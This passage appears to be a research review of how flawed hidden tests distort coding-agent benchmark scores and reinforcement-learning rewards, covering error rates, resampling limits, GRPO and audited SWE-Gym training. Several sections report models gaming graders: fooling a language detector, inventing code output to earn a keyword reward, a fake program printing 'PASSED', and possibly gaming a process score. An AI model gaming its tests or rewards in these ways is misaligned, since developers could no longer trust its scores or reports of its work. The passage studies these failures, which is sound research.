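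Error rates can differ between agents. An agent that fixes the reported case and ignores related ones will have a high a if the tests cover only the reported case. An agent that remembers the original fix will have a low b, because it knows the names and messages that strict tests check for. If two agents are both right 70% of the time and a is 10% for both, the one with a b of 25% would score 55.5% and the one with a b of 10% would score 66%.

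On WebArena, scoring by the benchmark's rules put GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL in the opposite order from the experts' ranking. All 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified changed rank under SWE-ABS's strengthened tests, though often by tiny margins.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If a test accepts 10% of incorrect runs and rejects 25% of correct ones, an agent that succeeds on about 29% of its runs also scores about 29%, although one in seven runs is mislabeled. A score can therefore be accurate even if many of its labels are wrong, which matters to anyone who reuses those labels for training.

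### Recovering the true rate

An evaluator who knows a and b can solve the formula for t:

t = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the weaker agent in the first row, this gives (0.49 − 0.10) / 0.65 = 0.60. The calculation fails if a and b add up to 1, because the tests then accept correct and incorrect work equally often and the pass rate does not depend on t. When the sum is close to 1, small errors in the observed pass rate become large errors in t. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, an error of one point becomes an error of ten points.

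The larger difficulty is that a and b must be right for this agent on these tasks, and most audits measure something else. The rate a is the share of wrong patches that pass. TestJack's 34.4% and the 26.1% that Zhang and colleagues report are instead shares of passing patches that are wrong, which depend on the agent's ability as well as on the tests. If a is 10% and b is zero, about 2% of passing patches are wrong for an agent that actually solves 80% of the tasks, but 29% are wrong for one that solves 20%.

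TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs but didn't examine the 4,375 failed runs, so the true success rate depends on how many of those were correct. If none were, a (the share of wrong runs that passed) would be 26% and the true success rate 33%. If a fifth were correct, a would be 31%, b (the share of correct runs that failed) 23% and the true success rate 43%.

An evaluator can avoid estimating a and b by checking a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures. The true rate is then

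observed rate × share of passes that are correct + (1 − observed rate) × share of failures that are correct

For the weaker agent, 92% of the passes and 29% of the failures are correct, which again gives 60%. This works even if the tests are uninformative, but the evaluator has to repeat it for each agent and still decide what each task requires.

### The limit on repeated sampling

A developer can let a model attempt a task many times and submit the first attempt that passes the available tests. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and passing, a 10% chance of being wrong but passing, and a 40% chance of failing.

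| Attempts allowed | Chance that one passes | Chance of submitting a correct answer | Share of submissions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 83% |
| 5 | 99% | 82% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 83% | 83% |

If each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and accepted, and a 10% chance of being wrong and accepted, more attempts make it more likely that one is accepted. But the first accepted answer still has only a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, chance of being correct. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will therefore do better, however many attempts the weaker model gets.

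Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (originally titled "Inference Scaling fLaws"), measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked those programs with much larger test suites. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, so several models could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

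Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share rises as t falls even if a stays the same, so a higher rate for weaker models doesn't show that the tests were more lenient towards them. The paper's conclusion holds whether or not they were, because the share of wrong programs among those that pass sets the limit.

#### Why later attempts are riskier

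In the table above, all tasks are equally hard. In practice, easy tasks pass early, so later attempts go to the hard ones. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and each attempt has an 80% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and a 2% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. For the other half, which are hard, the chances are 5% for a correct answer and 10% for a wrong one. After one attempt per task, 12% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 35% after unlimited attempts.

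A failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard. In this example, one failure raises that probability from 50% to 83%. If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a correct one, allowing a single attempt has an expected value of 0.185 per task, and allowing a second lowers it to 0.10.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs. With that cost ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even when they assumed computation was free. At a high enough cost, the best choice was not to attempt the task. The share of wrong answers grew much more slowly with the number of attempts for some models than for others, and they couldn't explain why.

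They consider wrong rejects less of a problem because another attempt may pass, and leave open whether tests ever reject every correct solution in practice. The SWE-Gym audit suggests that some tests come close to doing so. Suppose a model solves a task correctly 60% of the time, and the tests accept 5% of its correct patches and 10% of its wrong ones. Only 43% of the accepted patches are then correct, so the developer would do better to skip the tests and submit the first attempt, which has a 60% chance of being correct.

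#### Ways to raise the limit

The limit applies to a fixed test that only passes or fails an answer. A judge that gives each answer a score can use a stricter threshold. If that cut the chance of a wrong pass from 10% to 1% and the chance of a correct pass from 50% to 25%, then 96% of the accepted answers would be correct, though the model would need more attempts. *ROC-n-reroll*, a 2025 study of imperfect judges, proves that accuracy on a task depends on the judge's ROC curve, which shows what share of correct and incorrect answers it accepts at each threshold.

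A developer can also use more computation for checking. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, 2025) had a model generate many answers and check them itself. Results kept improving as they scaled this up, and Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook o1-preview, another 2024 model. The limit applies to submitting the first answer that passes a fixed test, so it doesn't rule out these gains from choosing among many checked answers.

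### How rewards change a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, attempts that pass the tests earn a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and many versions also divide this difference by the spread of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Before any such division, each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, so training makes attempts like the two that passed more likely and attempts like the other six less likely.

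If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A task the model never solves therefore wastes computation but does little harm, whether it is too hard or its tests are too strict.

A strict test does more damage if the model sometimes passes it. In one pandas task, the issue asks for a warning when users pass JSON text directly to a function, but doesn't give the wording. The hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one training group added a warning. Two used the expected sentence and passed, while four others failed only because they worded the warning differently. Those four got the same negative advantage that an attempt that fixed nothing would have received, so the model learned to prefer the developers' wording.

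A correct patch and a wrong one in the same group can both pass a weak test. They then get the same advantage, so training reinforces both over the attempts that failed, without favouring the correct one. If all the passing patches are wrong, training reinforces only wrong patches.

### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested how much these errors matter by training the small model Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks from SWE-Gym:

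- **Original** tasks kept their statements and tests.
- **Filtered** tasks were original tasks without any that the model had never solved in eight attempts. Further sometimes-solved tasks took their place.
- **Audited** tasks had passed the check for strict tests described earlier.
- **Audited with added tests** were the same audited tasks, with new tests for 143 of them to catch wrong patches.

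The original and audited sets have the same number of tasks that were never solved and nearly the same average difficulty. They share 314 tasks, and only 42 of the audited tasks have repaired statements, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of replacing flawed tasks with sound ones.

Each set was used for three training runs with different random seeds. Each run had 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task. The trained models were then tested on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro.

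| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Audited with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. On each benchmark, the results of individual audited and original runs overlap. Averaged over both benchmarks, all three audited runs gained more than all three original runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the two sets of tasks were equally good. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that auditing tasks improves training.

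The benefit might be greater for a developer who uses SWE-Gym without any screening, because even the original set had been through the first round.

#### Why filtering by success rate didn't help

The original set contained 57 never-solved tasks with strict tests. They made up 11.1% of the training groups but only 0.9% of the groups with unequal rewards, which are the only groups that can change the model. Another 85 tasks with strict tests were sometimes solved and made up 19.5% of the groups with unequal rewards.

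Dropping the tasks that were never solved therefore removed many flawed tasks but hardly any of the misleading training signal. In the filtered set, tasks that had strict tests and were sometimes solved still accounted for 19.9% of the groups with unequal rewards.

Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect checks from 20 tasks that the model sometimes solved and regraded the failed attempts, 30% of which then passed. Of the 49 groups with unequal rewards, 26 contained at least one such attempt, so in about half of them training discouraged the model from writing a patch that failed only because of a suspect check.

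The filtered set had the most usable groups (those with unequal rewards), so the audited set's advantage doesn't come from having more of them. It may come from fewer misleading rewards, or from including hard tasks that the model could learn to solve. Never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the usable groups in the audited set but only 2.6% in the original set. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

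The result for the filtered set is also uncertain, because one of its three runs did unusually badly on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain rises from 0.9 to 2.3 points, which is more than the original set's but still less than the audited set's.

#### Adding tests for wrong patches

The added tests caught 25% of the wrongly accepted patches in a sample of passing patches from training. They changed the scores by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between runs.

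On the tasks with added tests, the reward during training was about 13 points lower. This seems to reflect stricter grading rather than slower learning, because Zhang and colleagues got a similar drop when they applied the same tests to patches from the audited runs, which had trained without them. In the two pairs of runs they compared, the model trained with the added tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the other model would have, so it had barely learned to avoid the mistakes those tests catch.

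### Random and systematic reward errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens to GRPO if the reward is sometimes wrong at random. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − b and an incorrect one earns a, so the difference is

J = 1 − a − b

J also determines whether a true success rate can be recovered from an observed one. In Rad and colleagues' theoretical model, if J is positive, correct answers become more common and training eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with perfect rewards, but errors slow it down. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, there is no consistent improvement, and if J is negative, the trained model unlearns the task. When they added random errors to the rewards of a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, its accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J, as predicted.

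Hidden tests, however, make systematic errors rather than random ones. They accept the same wrong patch every time, and their error rates vary between tasks. If a task's tests reject every patch the model writes, b is 1 and a is 0, so J is zero for that task even if its average across tasks is well above zero.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such systematic errors by deliberately adding them to the grading of an arithmetic task. With correct grading, their two models improved from about 20% correct answers to 90%.

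| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects all answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers within a set distance of the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

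Wrong rejections mostly caused delays because the models found ways around them. When the grader rejected English, one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector. A coding agent can't get around a strict test as easily if the test requires a message that appears nowhere in the task. Egashira and colleagues note that a model learns nothing about a type of question if the grader rejects all its answers to that type. The coding tasks that were never solved are closer to this case.

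The effect of a wrong accept depended on what the model had to do to earn the reward. The model could use the word "Certainly" by adding an opening phrase to otherwise normal reasoning, but to use "python" it began writing code and inventing the output, which made its answers worse. More generally, the outcome depended on how common the rewarded habit was before training and on whether answers with that habit were better or worse than average.

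The grader's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the harm to the models. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because the one-sided reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

### Why wrong accepts made no measurable difference

These results seem to conflict with the SWE-Gym experiment, in which catching a quarter of the wrong accepts didn't detectably improve the model. This is partly because the experiment could detect only a fairly large effect. About half of the wrong accepts were on tasks with no added tests, and with three runs per set, a small improvement would be indistinguishable from the variation between runs.

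The final benchmarks could also fail to show an improvement, because their ordinary hidden tests accept wrong patches too. A model that wrote fewer such patches would not score higher for it. *Arctic-SWE* does report a gain from strengthening tests on 4,889 tasks where they had been too loose, but the result comes from single training runs.

The errors also differ from the planted ones, which rewarded the word "python" on every arithmetic problem, so the model could learn one habit that worked on all of them. A patch that ignores an argument in pandas passes because of a gap in that task's tests, and the same mistake won't help with a different task. In the SWE-Gym runs without the added tests, about 19% of the passing patches on the tasks those tests covered would have failed them. That share stayed about the same throughout training, so the model didn't seem to be learning to exploit the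 gaps.

A separate study, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding one with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about a hundred generated tests. After 400 steps, with five seeds per version, accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 points higher with the generated tests, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the generated tests didn't grow during training. For most of the recurring errors examined, the model had already produced the same wrong output before this training.

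However, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing wrong accepts, because the generated tests also introduced wrong rejects. An audit found that only 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the generated tests were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. These wrong rejects could have cancelled out some of the benefit.

Both experiments used small models and fairly short training. A stronger model might find a flaw it can exploit on many tasks, such as the weakness in the old SWE-bench Pro grader that let a fake Python program print "PASSED". Such a flaw would resemble the planted keyword much more than a missed edge case does. The results are therefore somewhat reassuring about scattered gaps in tests, but not about flaws of this kind.

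### Choosing training runs by process quality

Developers also train models directly on recorded runs, usually keeping those that passed. If the probabilities are the same as in the first example of repeated sampling, 17% of the kept runs are wrong, and collecting more runs doesn't change that share. The share would be higher on harder tasks.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest using AgentLens's process score to choose better training examples from the passing runs. They describe an experiment that would test this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on high-scoring passing runs and another on an equal number of randomly chosen passing runs, then comparing the two on new tasks. They did not run it, so their work does not show whether choosing runs by this score improves training.

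Filtering the training data could help by removing runs in which the agent repeats failed edits. But only about a tenth of the passing runs were Lucky Passes, so removing them would change the data much less than keeping only the Ideal runs, which make up a fifth of the total.

The experiment would also need to control for differences other than process quality. Ten of the 47 tasks account for 63% of the Lucky Passes, and some models produce far more of them than others. High-scoring runs would therefore come from a different mix of tasks and models than randomly chosen runs. If training on the high-scoring runs worked better, easier tasks or a stronger source model might explain it. A fair comparison would choose both sets from the same tasks and source models and limit them to the same total length.

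Selecting by process score alone could also keep the tidy but wrong leap-year run and discard the unusual correct one. A third set, chosen by rerunning the patches on stronger tests, would show whether correctness or tidiness matters more.

Sahoo and colleagues also propose using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. This seems riskier than using it to choose examples, because the model could learn habits that raise the score without improving its work, such as reading every file before editing any. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that a model could quickly adopt such a habit, and that the harm would depend on whether the habit makes its patches worse.
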